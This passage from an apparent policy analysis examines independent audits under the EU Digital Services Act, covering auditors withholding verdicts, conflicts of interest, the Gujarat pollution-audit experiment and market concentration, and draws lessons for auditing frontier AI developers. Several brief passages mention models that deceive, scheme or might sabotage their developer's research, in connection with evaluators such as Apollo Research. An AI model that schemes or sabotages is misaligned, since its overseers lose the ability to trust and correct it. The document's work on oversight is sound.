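The Commission had not formally addressed the disclaimers when Albert wrote about them in December 2025. Its earlier texts tend to support Holznagel's view. In its explanation of the audit regulation, the Commission wrote that audits give the public and regulators an independent assessment of compliance. Recital 16 of the regulation lists enforcement actions among the sources that can inform an auditor's comments, which implies that an auditor should draw on an investigation and continue the audit. But recitals are not binding, and neither text directly addresses duties already under investigation.

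Without a clear answer, auditors continued the practice in the second round, and it spread to X. X's new auditor, BDO, left ten duties open in 2025 while it waited for the Commission. FTI had earlier criticised X's compliance with several of these. For instance, it had found X's safeguards against manipulative design insufficient and had given negative conclusions on assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The 2025 report doesn't show whether X had improved in these areas. X had also cited the investigation as a reason not to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, because the Commission might eventually disagree with them.

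Auditors may have to wait years for the Commission to finish its investigations. By January 2026 it had concluded three of the 15 that KPMG counted. The investigation into X's systemic-risk duties, which began in December 2023, was still open two years later. An appeal could prolong the uncertainty. It will not be clear whether auditors withheld fewer verdicts in 2026 until the remaining companies have published their reports.

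### Access and investigations in an AI audit law

The phrase "all data necessary for the performance of the audit" would cover most of what an auditor needs from a frontier developer, but the developer could dispute each item. A statute should therefore name at least four:

- **Model weights.** The auditor has to test the model itself, including versions without safety filters, and check that customers use the same model. It can do this on the developer's computers without taking a copy. To confirm that two copies are identical, it can compute a digital fingerprint of each, a short string that changes if anyone alters the weights.
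- **Internal deployments.** The DSA's access rights relate to a public service. An AI law would have to cover models that only employees or other AI systems use, with a list of these models, their permissions and the logs of what they did.
- **Training records.** These include the use of computing hardware, the intermediate versions of a model and every safety test the developer started, including those it abandoned.
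- **Staff.** The auditor should choose whom to interview and be able to speak to them without managers present. FTI never got to interview the experts it had identified at X.

A statute can help most with evidence that the developer withholds. It can set a deadline in days for each request, require the auditor to publish a list of unanswered requests, and let the regulator fine the developer for them. It can also specify which records must exist. If the developer cannot produce the log of a safety test, the auditor can then record a breach without finding out whether the log was lost, hidden or never made. The law should also say how to handle legal privilege, for example by letting an independent lawyer decide disputed cases. But an auditor will still miss a document if neither the law nor the developer's staff gives it a reason to ask.

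The law cannot as easily address evidence that the auditor does not look for. It can prescribe a minimum set of tests, forbid general clauses that exclude algorithms or models, and require the auditor to state what it tested under each duty. An unambitious auditor could meet all these requirements and still avoid the most revealing experiments, so the regulator would need to inspect the auditor's working papers and repeat some of the tests.

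Refusals to judge because of an investigation are the easiest of the three kinds to eliminate, because they result from policy, not missing facts. Auditors must still be able to answer "no conclusion" in other cases. If nobody has a reliable method for establishing whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, an honest auditor should say so. An auditor forced by law to choose between "positive" and "negative" would only be guessing.

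If an AI law says nothing about investigations, auditors will probably decline to give a conclusion on matters under investigation, as they did under the DSA. Because regulators tend to investigate the most serious suspicions, the audits would have gaps where gaps do the most harm. An inquiry into whether a developer skipped tests for biological weapons risks could stop every audit of those tests for years, during which the company might release several new models. A better rule would require the auditor to finish its work and give a conclusion based on its own evidence, which would not bind the regulator. It would also protect an auditor who acted carefully from liability if the regulator later disagreed.

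Running both at once raises two reasonable objections. A published audit could alert a developer to what the regulator is looking for, and the developer could present a favourable conclusion as proof of innocence. The regulator could address the first by delaying publication of the relevant part, as it might for findings that are dangerous to disclose. To address the second, the law can state that a favourable conclusion is no defence and require the auditor to revisit that conclusion if the regulator later establishes a breach.

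## Auditors chosen and paid by the audited company

Each platform picks its auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. This was true of the firms that declined to judge Facebook, TikTok and X. The DSA limits what other business the auditor may do with the platform, how long it may serve and what kind of fee it may charge. These rules did not stop X from replacing its first auditor after a critical report. In an experiment with polluting factories in India, auditors behaved very differently when the factories no longer chose them.

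### The independence rules

Article 37(3) of the DSA, as reproduced by Prighter, requires the auditor to be independent of the platform and of any legal person connected to it. The auditor may not provide non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

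The ban on other services covers only work related to the audit. The European Commission's examples, in recital 8 of the audit regulation, include advice on governance, staff training, software development, content moderation and internal compliance tests. A firm that audits the platform's accounts can still do the DSA audit, so an auditor may have more business to protect than the DSA contract. The ten-year limit will not force any platform to change its auditor until the 2030s.

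Under Article 4 of the audit regulation, the platform checks that a firm meets the conditions before hiring it. The next annual audit examines whether the platform complied with Article 37, including in its choice of auditor. If the same firm does both audits, it must explain how it stayed objective while reviewing its own appointment. This was usual in the second round, when 17 of the first 19 services kept their auditor.

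The auditors' declarations of independence can leave gaps. FTI declared that the staff it used for X's first audit had not worked on any X matter in the previous 12 months and would not do so in the next 12. But the law applies the restriction to the whole organisation, and the declaration does not rule out related work by other FTI staff. FTI also said it had checked for conflicts of interest. BDO, X's second auditor, declared that it provides assurance and "related permissible professional services" to X, but did not list them.

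### What is known about fees

Almost nothing is publicly known about what the audits cost. Google blacked out the fees in its contract with EY, and X published only the word "confidential" where its contract with BDO should have been. The audit regulation does not list the fee among the items the contract must include.

Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much an auditor depends on its client. They would also need to know what the client pays the firm for other work, and how both sums compare with the revenue of the office or partner responsible. A €2 million contract matters little to a global firm but may decide the career of the partner who won it. A very low fee also suggests that the auditor did little work.

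### How X replaced its auditor

FTI, a consulting firm outside the Big Four, completed its audit of X in August 2024. Albert found that X was the only one of the 19 services to receive negative conclusions on its duties concerning systemic risk. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how far they spread. FTI criticised X for treating the policy only as a safeguard and wanted it to assess the risks of leaving the posts up as well. FTI also found that X measured its safeguards only by how much prohibited content they had missed.

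X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) shows that the company accepted many of the smaller recommendations. It repaired its contact page, promised clearer explanations of why users see an advertisement, and agreed to record board discussions of risk assessments. But it declined the recommendations on assessing and mitigating systemic risks because it wanted to wait for the Commission's decision on those duties. It declined recommendations on its advertising archive in an almost identical paragraph.

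Waiting is reasonable if a change is expensive and the Commission might later consider it unnecessary. Waiting is harder to justify when FTI recommends that X measure whether its safeguards work. Article 35 requires "effective" measures, so X would need to test their effectiveness under almost any interpretation. Article 37(6) also requires a company that declines a recommendation to set out any alternative measures it has taken to address the breach, and X entered "Not applicable" for these.

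X agreed audit terms with BDO on 26 March 2025. BDO's report, which X (2025) dates to 1 September, covers 75 duties. BDO withheld judgement on the ten under investigation, including those on systemic risk. For 14 others, it checked only the design of X's processes. It gave each of the remaining 51 one of the two positive grades.

The two auditors also differed on the protection of minors under Article 28(1), a duty outside the investigation. FTI had failed X because X accepted whatever age a user gave unless it had evidence to the contrary. X replied that minors were a very small proportion of its users, that FTI's proposed standard for age checks conflicted with the DSA's limits on collecting personal data, and that it would wait for the Commission's guidelines. BDO gave X a positive grade, although the guidelines came out in July 2025, just after the period BDO examined. X may have improved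 its protection of minors between the two audits, but it had not promised FTI any new measures.

BDO also had to judge how X had treated FTI. It gave X a positive grade on the duty to cooperate with auditors, even though FTI had requested documents that it never received.

Albert's account includes no explanation from X for changing auditors, and X could have had several innocent reasons. The DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor, and some other EU audit regimes require regular changes. X may have preferred an accounting firm that follows ISAE 3000, as EY does. FTI had used the standards of ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, and its report contained contradictions. FTI may also have been too expensive or unwilling to continue. If X hoped for a better overall grade, it did not get one, because BDO's opinion was also negative.

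Albert argues that X changed auditors strategically, hiring one it could expect to withhold its opinions. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, and X could see from the first-round reports that other members avoided judging duties under investigation. However, X would probably have got the same result from EY, Deloitte or KPMG, so the choice of BDO is weak evidence of its motive. This shared practice still means that a platform under investigation can avoid a second unfavourable verdict by switching to one of the usual firms, without any improper agreement.

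Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditor. If their reasons were unrelated to their results, the chance of the most heavily criticised service being one of them was 2 in 19, or about 11%, which is suggestive but far from proof. AliExpress does not fit the strategic explanation, because its first auditor, KPMG, had already withheld its verdicts on systemic risk.

### The capture argument

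Auditor capture occurs when an auditor favours a client in its judgements because it depends on that client's fees. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned of this in 2021, when the DSA was still a proposal. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics raised it again in a joint statement, *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, while the Commission was preparing the audit regulation. Both organisations, which investigate platforms without having contracts with them, feared that auditors would cater to platforms to keep lucrative contracts.

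The full argument needs five premises:

1. The auditor wants to keep the client.
2. The client benefits from a favourable report.
3. The client can replace an auditor it finds too critical.
4. The auditor has room to be lenient without getting caught.
5. Liability, reputation and public oversight are too weak to outweigh these incentives.

Auditors presumably want to keep their clients, although nobody can say how much the contracts are worth to them. The ban on contingent fees does not remove this incentive, because it covers only the fee for the current audit. Suppose a firm earns €1 million a year in profit from a platform and could serve it for another five years. If a harsh report raises the risk of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, it costs the firm an expected €2 million in future profits, even though the fee for the report itself stays the same.

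A favourable report can help a platform with regulators as well as the public. The European Commission's (2026) decision on X has a section on a claim about "the conclusions of the independent audit", which suggests that X cited its audit in its defence. X's change of auditor shows that a platform can drop a critical firm, and neither Article 37 nor the audit regulation requires the platform to give a reason.

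Auditors have more room for leniency when a duty is vague. An auditor that finds required information missing from two messages in a sample of 30 can hardly report that all 30 were complete without falsifying its records. On systemic risk, it can often choose the milder of two defensible grades. Capture should therefore be most visible where the law is vague, and the first-round results fit that. Auditors failed many platforms on deadlines and statistics, but only FTI failed a platform on systemic risk. However, honest auditors who did not know how to judge the vague duties could have produced the same pattern.

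Most of the 17 services that kept their auditor had received a negative opinion. This seems to count against the argument, because it suggests that platforms did not usually replace an auditor for criticizing them. But most of that criticism concerned procedures that a platform can correct fairly cheaply, so keeping the auditor doesn't show how these platforms would have reacted to a finding that their recommender systems endangered children.

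### What restrains auditors in finance

Defenders of the system can point out that companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. Investors rely on these audits, and a firm that approves false accounts risks lawsuits, fines and the loss of other clients. No single platform should be worth that risk to a Big Four firm. Regulators do punish accountants, but the threat of a fine does not always prevent misconduct. According to Albert, the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X or the DSA.

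Financial auditors in the United States also have a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It examines a selection of audits by each of the largest firms every year and has to publish the results. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), which Columbia Law School hosts, gives the share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies:

| Inspection year | Share with serious deficiencies |
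|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

A serious deficiency means that the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been correct. The post questions the sudden improvement in 2025 because the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The American securities regulator had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and the post suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the inspector may have become more lenient.

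Financial auditing, where companies also pay their auditors, therefore relies on outside inspection. Even so, at least a fifth of the examined audits fell seriously short in three of the four years. Neither Article 37 nor the audit regulation creates a similar inspector for platform audits. Liability is probably weaker too, because a teenager harmed by a recommender system would struggle to trace the harm to a lenient audit, whereas an investor who loses money because of false accounts can at least calculate the loss.

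When clients choose their auditors, an auditor can win business by being known as lenient, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They also cite research on credit-rating agencies, which are usually paid by the companies they rate. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

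### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure the pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator. Some of the rules were stricter than the DSA's. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while researchers estimated that a complete audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

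Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly selected about half of the factories for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the others continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
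- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the factories that still chose their auditor, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Factories under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest improved most.

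Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the researchers found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes support one another. A factory could secretly pay an auditor to report lower readings if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeating them would have less effect if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to cover the measurements. The researchers also found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reports further, but it did not come from the random comparison.

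The Gujarat results suggest that an audit firm's judgement can depend heavily on who hires it and whether anyone checks its work. They don't show how much platform audits would improve. Many of the Gujarat audits were too cheap to be genuine, and there is no comparable evidence about the DSA audits. A second team can check a reading of a factory's boiler smoke by measuring it again, but no instrument can measure whether a platform took a risk to elections seriously enough. The factories probably cut their pollution because the regulator punished high readings severely, so better audits would achieve less under a regulator that rarely acts on them.

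AI audits fall between these cases. If an auditor reports that a model failed 12 of 100 tests for help with cyberattacks, a second team can repeat the tests on the same version and compare the results, allowing for random variation because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The second team would have much more trouble checking the auditor's view that managers gave the results enough weight.

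### Remedies for AI audits

A legislature could weaken the auditor's dependence on an AI developer in several ways:

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The developer cannot choose a lenient firm or drop a critical one | The regulator may choose badly or under political pressure |
| Developers pay into a common pool | The auditor's pay does not come from its client | A fee that is too low leads to superficial work |
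| The developer must give reasons for dismissing its auditor | Retaliation becomes easier to detect | The developer can give a vague or misleading reason |
| Auditors rotate more often | Each client is worth less in future fees | Every new auditor has to learn the developer's systems |

Combining assigned auditors with pooled fees comes closest to the system in Gujarat and addresses the conflict of interest most directly. But a purely random draw would probably not work for frontier AI, because few firms have the necessary skills. A regulator could keep a list of approved auditors, exclude those with conflicts of interest and match the rest to the work. It could base each fee on the number of models and tests rather than a flat rate, and collect the money from developers in advance. AlgorithmWatch asked for similar changes to platform audits, including more oversight of how platforms select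 auditors and funding for non-profit auditors that is independent of the platforms.

If legislators prefer to let developers choose, they should at least require reasons for a dismissal. A duty to give reasons can achieve little by itself, because a company can paste the same paragraph under several recommendations, as X did in its replies to FTI. The outgoing auditor should therefore give the regulator its own account of the change of auditor and hand its working papers to its successor. The successor should have to examine every unresolved negative finding and report whether the developer has fixed it. Under this rule, BDO would have had to establish whether X had ever assessed the risks of its recommender systems as FTI recommended.

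Rotating auditors more often looks less promising by itself. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors still filed false reports. If the developer chooses each new auditor, frequent rotation also lets it look for a more lenient one without having to explain the change. A fixed term of three or four years would work better if the developer could neither renew it nor end it early without the regulator's consent. The auditor would then have no renewal to hope for and little reason to fear dismissal. It might still hope for consulting work afterwards, so the ban on other services should last longer than 12 months and cover all paid work for the developer.

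Whichever remedies a legislature chooses, the regulator should repeat some tests unannounced, because an auditor that no longer depends on the developer's money may still do as little work as possible. In Gujarat, the package that made auditors more truthful included a one-in-five chance that a reading would be repeated. An AI regulator could begin with tests of dangerous capabilities, because a false assurance there could do the most harm and a second team can repeat the tests.

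## Why so few firms do this work

A regulator can assign auditors, or make companies change them more often, only if several capable firms want the job. Three accounting firms did 17 of the 19 platform audits in the first round. Perhaps few other firms were able or willing to do the work, or perhaps the platforms preferred firms they already knew. A legislature planning AI audits needs to know which, because training more auditors won't help if clients never consider hiring them.

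### Who audited whom

In 2024 EY audited Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and five Google services (Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube). Deloitte audited Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando, and KPMG audited AliExpress, Amazon's store and TikTok. X hired FTI, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, hired Holistic AI, which specialises in checking AI systems. Zornetta credits EY with nine audits, which brings her tally to 18 rather than the 19 listed here, but the companies she lists as EY's clients had ten designated services between them.

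The following year, X moved to BDO, and AliExpress left KPMG for a firm that Albert does not name. No other services changed auditors. Pornhub, Shein, Stripchat and XVideos published their first audits that year. Shein's *Digital Services Act* page names Deloitte as its auditor, and FTI audited Pornhub.

| Auditor | Services, 2024 | Corporate groups, 2024 | Services, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 5 | 10 |
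| Deloitte | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| KPMG | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| FTI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holistic AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BDO | – | – | 1 |
| Not identified (AliExpress, Stripchat, XVideos) | – | – | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 23 |

BDO, the only confirmed newcomer of 2025, added little variety because it belongs to the European Contact Group, like EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Members of the group did 17 of the 19 audits in 2024 and at least 18 of the 23 in 2025.

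Market shares for 2026 cannot be calculated until the remaining companies publish their audit reports, but Scott and Jahangir report that FTI kept Pornhub as a client.

### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage market share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight, so a two-firm market split 80–20 scores 6,800, while one split 50–50 scores 5,000.

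In 2024 the five auditors had shares of 52.6%, 21.1%, 15.8%, 5.3% and 5.3%:

52.6² + 21.1² + 15.8² + 5.3² + 5.3² ≈ 3,500

Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A score of 3,500 is equivalent to slightly fewer than three equal-sized firms sharing the market.

The figure overstates how often platforms independently chose EY. Google has one contract with EY for five services, Meta used EY for both of its services, and Microsoft used Deloitte for Bing and LinkedIn. Nine of the 19 audits therefore came from three corporate groups that each used a single firm. If each group counts once, EY loses its majority, with five of 13 clients, and Deloitte and KPMG have three each. The index falls to about 2,700, which is still high.

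The 2025 index depends heavily on who did the three audits whose auditors are unidentified. It was about 2,550 if three different newcomers did them and 3,800 if EY did all three, so the market may have become either more or less concentrated. Neither figure measures revenue, because the platforms keep the fees secret, and an audit of YouTube presumably costs far more than one of Zalando.

### Plenty of firms may be willing

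An audit market can be concentrated, with a few firms doing most of the work, without auditors being scarce. Auditors are scarce when a company looking for one would find few firms able and willing to take the job. If everyone in a town uses the same dentist, the market is concentrated, but dentists are scarce only if new patients can't get an appointment.

All 19 services in the first round found an auditor, and X and AliExpress also managed to switch auditors. A platform that searched for an auditor and failed to find one would be the clearest sign of scarcity. Firms outside the group of known auditors also want the work. *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, an advertisement by Grant Thornton, an accounting firm outside the Big Four, offers the complete audit and claims experience with DSA audits. It names no client, so that experience may come from advising companies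 that other firms audited.

Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published audits by December 2025, but this is not evidence that auditors turned them away. KPMG gives their designation dates as 31 May and 10 July 2024, so under the DSA's timetable for new services, Temu had until about the end of December 2025 and XNXX until February 2026.

Existing business relationships explain the concentration at least as well. Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already had such relationships with the platforms. EY, for example, already audited the accounts of Alphabet (Google's parent), Apple and Meta, and Deloitte audited Microsoft's. A firm that already works for a company knows its systems and has passed its purchasing checks. Grant Thornton offers the DSA audit only to companies whose accounts it does not audit, though the DSA does not require this. If EY had followed the same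 policy, it would have lost at least eight of its ten audits.

### What might keep other firms out

Consulting is the most obvious obstacle. Zornetta points out that the ban on selling related services to a platform extends to the other companies in the auditor's network. If a platform has hired one Big Four firm to design its risk assessment and another to train its moderators, only two of the four can bid for the audit, and one of those may prefer to compete for the next consulting contract. Grant Thornton presents this choice in its advertisement, offering either to audit a platform or to help it correct what an auditor has found.

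This could explain why PwC was the only Big Four firm that did none of the first-round audits. Terzis and colleagues had expected all four to enter the market. But PwC could equally have bid and lost, or considered the fees too low for the risk. No public list shows which firms advise each platform, so outsiders can't count how many the rule excluded.

Expertise is another possible barrier. The DSA requires auditors to have proven expertise in risk management as well as technical competence. A recital of the audit regulation adds knowledge of the law and of systemic risks to society. Few organisations meet all these criteria, and Zornetta concludes that the requirement significantly narrows the field. She also doubts whether the large accounting firms had the specialised knowledge to evaluate content moderation. If they lacked it and still won 17 of the 19 audits, the requirement had little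 effect on who got the work. It may still have discouraged smaller firms from applying, because a well-known accounting firm can more easily persuade a client that it has "proven expertise" in a type of audit nobody has done before.

Many in the audit industry disliked the standard of reasonable assurance. Zornetta found few precedents for applying it to qualitative company systems, even in environmental and social reporting. Pablo Zalba, who contributed to the Commission's consultation, wanted limited assurance instead. Auditors risk liability when they give a firm conclusion on a vague duty, and Albert sees this risk as a reason they refused to judge duties under investigation.

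Those refusals suggest that liability has changed what auditors conclude more than it has reduced their number. EY and KPMG accepted the work and protected themselves by withholding verdicts. But the published reports can't show how many firms were too worried about liability to bid. Liability probably discourages small firms more, since a claim that a global network could pay might bankrupt a company with 50 employees, although one smaller firm, Holistic AI, did agree to audit Wikipedia.

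The small size of the market is less discussed than other obstacles but may be the most important. If a firm had to spend €2 million on a method, software and trained staff before its first DSA audit, EY could spread that cost over ten services, while a newcomer with one client would have to recover it all from a single fee. Newcomers also have few chances to win a client. Between the first two rounds, only two of the 19 services already being audited switched auditors, and six newly designated services needed one.

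The work per audit is also growing as codes of conduct and new rules come into scope. Compact expected reports in 2026 from all seven platforms that had signed the hate speech code, up from five the year before. The extra work favours firms that already have a team. But new clients keep arriving. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a first transparency report from WhatsApp Channels in August 2026. WhatsApp belongs to Meta, which may extend its arrangement with EY, but Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, all designated that same month, are better opportunities for newcomers.

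### Poor and unpopular clients

A mandatory audit costs a non-profit money that it can't recover from advertising. Planet Wikimedia's *How the Wikipedia model can help improve platform regulation* (2026) summarises recommendations by researchers from the University of Amsterdam and Eurecat, a Catalan research centre. They warn that yearly risk assessments and audits could disproportionately burden Wikipedia, which they consider a low-risk service governed largely by its volunteers. The summary includes no cost figure. This burden is a different problem from a shortage of auditors, since a non-profit might be unable to afford an audit even if several firms were willing to do it.

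Holistic AI's *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act* dates the completion of its first audit to 16 December 2024, more than three months after the first reports were due. The delay could have come from a difficult search for an affordable auditor or from slow work by either party, or the firm may have given the publication date instead. The date alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

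Auditors might also avoid clients that could hurt their own reputations. Pornhub and X both hired firms outside the Big Four, which is consistent with this. But Stripchat and XVideos found auditors too, Deloitte accepted Shein, a much-criticized fast-fashion marketplace, and KPMG accepted TikTok. FTI may have won the Pornhub audit by charging less, or because it had already audited X. None of the published audits contains a rejected request for a bid, which would be needed to show that the Big Four refuse such clients.

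There is therefore little evidence that many firms were unwilling to do this work. There is better evidence that the market was small, and that large clients chose firms they knew and then mostly stayed with them.

### Why joint audits have not widened the field

The European Commission allows several organisations to audit a platform together, so a specialist does not have to master the whole audit. Under Article 4(2) of the audit regulation, each organisation has to meet the independence rules by itself, but they can meet the expertise requirement jointly. For example, a university laboratory could run experiments on a video app with simulated teenage users, without needing to understand assurance standards, while an accounting firm checked the app's records.

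The known audits made little visible use of this option. Zornetta lists one firm for each of the 19 services. FTI Consulting (2024) named itself as the only auditing organisation in its report on X, and BDO (2025) attached an agreement between X and BDO alone. Some firms may have used outside experts in a smaller role, but no specialist appears as an equal partner in either report.

A lead firm has good reasons to keep the work to itself. If it took on a partner, it would have to share the fee, defend the partner's findings if the platform disputed them, and check that the partner was independent. That check might exclude a laboratory that had recently done paid research for the platform on related questions. Terzis and colleagues describe a similar problem in the audits of multinational companies, where a lead auditor often relies on another firm for one country's subsidiary. Regulators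 have repeatedly criticised the competence of these "component auditors". Lead firms struggle to coordinate them even when they share a brand name, and accountants and computer scientists would have even less in common.

The specialist may not want the job either. As junior partners in a commissioned audit, researchers used to working independently would have to accept confidentiality rules and let the lead firm decide which results belong in the report. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics called for a more diverse field of auditors in 2023, but allowing partnerships does little for diversity when neither the platform nor the lead firm has a reason to seek one. A law would have to require partnerships, at least for duties that depend on testing an algorithm.

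### Who could audit frontier developers

The market for auditing frontier developers would be smaller still. If a law covered five companies and each hired a different auditor, every auditor would have 20% of the market. The index would be 5 × 20², or 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated. A regulator would therefore learn more by asking how many qualified and independent firms each developer could choose from, and should not aim for a low index.

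Specialist evaluators have the rarest skill, testing what a model can do. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks without human help. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers. Both have tested models for leading developers. But they are small, with at most a few dozen employees each in 2025, while Grant Thornton claims more than 80,000 worldwide. If a thorough audit took 15 people six months, auditing six developers annually would take 45 person-years each year. METR and Apollo together could hardly supply that, even if they gave up their research.

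Not all staff at model evaluation organisations would be suited to audit work either. An expert in drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities may not know how to sample release decisions or test whether a compliance officer can overrule a manager. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report shows that evaluators can examine a developer's reasoning as well as its models, but reviewing one report is much less work than auditing a company.

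Large accounting firms have the staff and the experience with company records. They also have commercial ties to the developers:

- Google and Meta both develop advanced models, and EY already audits their platforms.
- PwC agreed in May 2024 to become the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.
- Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would give about 470,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude.

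The DSA's ban on related services might not cover the last two arrangements, because a customer or reseller does not necessarily provide a service to the developer. But PwC would earn less from reselling ChatGPT if an audit damaged ChatGPT's reputation. Deloitte's position is less clear, because a large customer wants to know whether a product is safe but also wants to avoid the embarrassment of having given an unsafe one to its entire workforce. An AI law should require auditors to disclose purchases, resale agreements and joint marketing, and should bar a firm from auditing a developer whose products it sells.

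Specialists have conflicts of interest too. Apollo worked with OpenAI in 2025 on training models to scheme less. If a developer paid for such a project, a rule like the DSA's would probably bar the evaluator from auditing that developer for the next 12 months. The same few people can both make models safer and check them, so consulting work would disqualify a larger share of AI auditors than of platform auditors. A legislature could relax the rule for published research that the developer did not fund, while keeping it for paid advice.

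Liability would also be a greater obstacle in AI audits than in platform audits. An auditor that overlooks missing information in a platform's emails is unlikely to face a ruinous claim. If an auditor approved an AI developer's safeguards and criminals then used the model to kill thousands of people, the claims could exceed the assets of any audit firm. Small evaluators might be unable to buy insurance, and large firms might accept the work only with disclaimers that made their reports useless. Auditors could reduce this risk by giving only limited assurance on questions that have no reliable test. Legal protection for auditors who acted carefully would also help.

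Two of the obstacles would probably be milder for audits of frontier AI developers. Companies that spend billions on computing can afford a thorough audit, though a university or a small non-profit might not be able to if lawmakers set the threshold low enough to cover it. And few auditors would be embarrassed to have a leading AI developer as a client.

Joint audits therefore make more sense for AI than they have for platforms. An accounting firm could examine governance and records, an evaluator could test the models, and a security company could try to steal the weights. The law could make each partner responsible for its own conclusions and let it publish them under its own name, to avoid the weaknesses of component auditing. The regulator could also pay for training and shared testing software several years before the first audits are due, because a newcomer is unlikely to make that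 investment for a chance at one of five clients.

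## Whether audit findings matched what the regulator found

The European Commission has investigated several designated services itself, but its findings are only a weak check on the auditors, who had given no conclusion on most of the duties those findings covered. The Commission fined X in December 2025, Temu in May 2026 and AliExpress in July 2026. It has also issued preliminary findings against Meta, TikTok and four pornography sites. These set out suspected breaches, and the companies can reply before the Commission decides.

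### Thirteen comparisons

The auditor and the Commission agree if both find a breach. The auditor has missed a breach if it passed a company that had broken the law, and raised a false alarm if it failed a company that had complied. Often their findings can't be compared, because the auditor gave no opinion or no audit is known.

| Service | Duty (DSA article) | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's finding | Result |
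|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Avoid deceptive design (25(1)) | FTI 2024: safeguards insufficient; BDO 2025: none | Breach, December 2025 | Agreement, then no opinion |
| X | Keep an advertising archive (39) | FTI 2024: recommended changes; BDO 2025: none | Breach, December 2025 | Partial agreement, then no opinion |
| Temu | Assess systemic risks (34) | No audit published by December 2025 | Breach, May 2026 | No known opinion |
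| Temu | Mitigate systemic risks (35) | No audit published by December 2025 | Preliminary breach, November 2026 | No known opinion |
| AliExpress | Assess and mitigate systemic risks (34, 35) | KPMG 2024: none | Breach, July 2026 | No opinion |
| Facebook | Handle reports and complaints, avoid deceptive design, give researchers data (16, 20, 25, 40(12)) | EY 2024: none | Preliminary breach, October 2025 | No opinion |
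| Facebook | Protect children under 13 (28, 34, 35) | EY 2024: none | Preliminary breach, 2026 | No opinion |
| TikTok | Keep an advertising archive (39) | KPMG 2024: none | Preliminary breach, May 2025; later settled | No opinion |
| TikTok | Give researchers data (40(12)) | KPMG 2024: none | Preliminary breach, October 2025 | No opinion |
| TikTok | Assess and mitigate the risks of addictive design (34, 35) | KPMG 2024: none | Preliminary breach, February 2026 | No opinion |
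| Pornhub | Protect minors (28(1)) | FTI 2025 and 2026: negative | Preliminary breach, 2026 | Agreement |
| Stripchat | Protect minors (28(1)) | 2025: positive | Preliminary breach, 2026 | Probable miss |
| XNXX | Protect minors (28(1)) | No audit published by December 2025 | Preliminary breach, 2026 | No known opinion |

The fine on X also covered researchers' access to data, which BDO also reached no conclusion on. The findings on Facebook also apply to Instagram. The fourth pornography site is XVideos, and KPMG does not give its grade on this duty.

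Nine of the 13 rows contain no verdict from an auditor. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that nine of 19 services received several disclaimers of opinion in the first round. Most auditors withhold judgement during an investigation, so the most informative comparisons are missing.

The agreements are also weaker evidence than they seem. The Commission published its preliminary findings on X's design, advertising archive and data access in July 2024, while FTI was still working on its audit, so FTI could have read them. FTI and the Commission may also have been objecting to different faults, since the Commission's objection on design was that anyone could buy the blue "verified" checkmark. The Commission was already investigating Pornhub when the first audit there came out. None of these cases is a clear example of an auditor discovering a major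 breach before the regulator suspected it.

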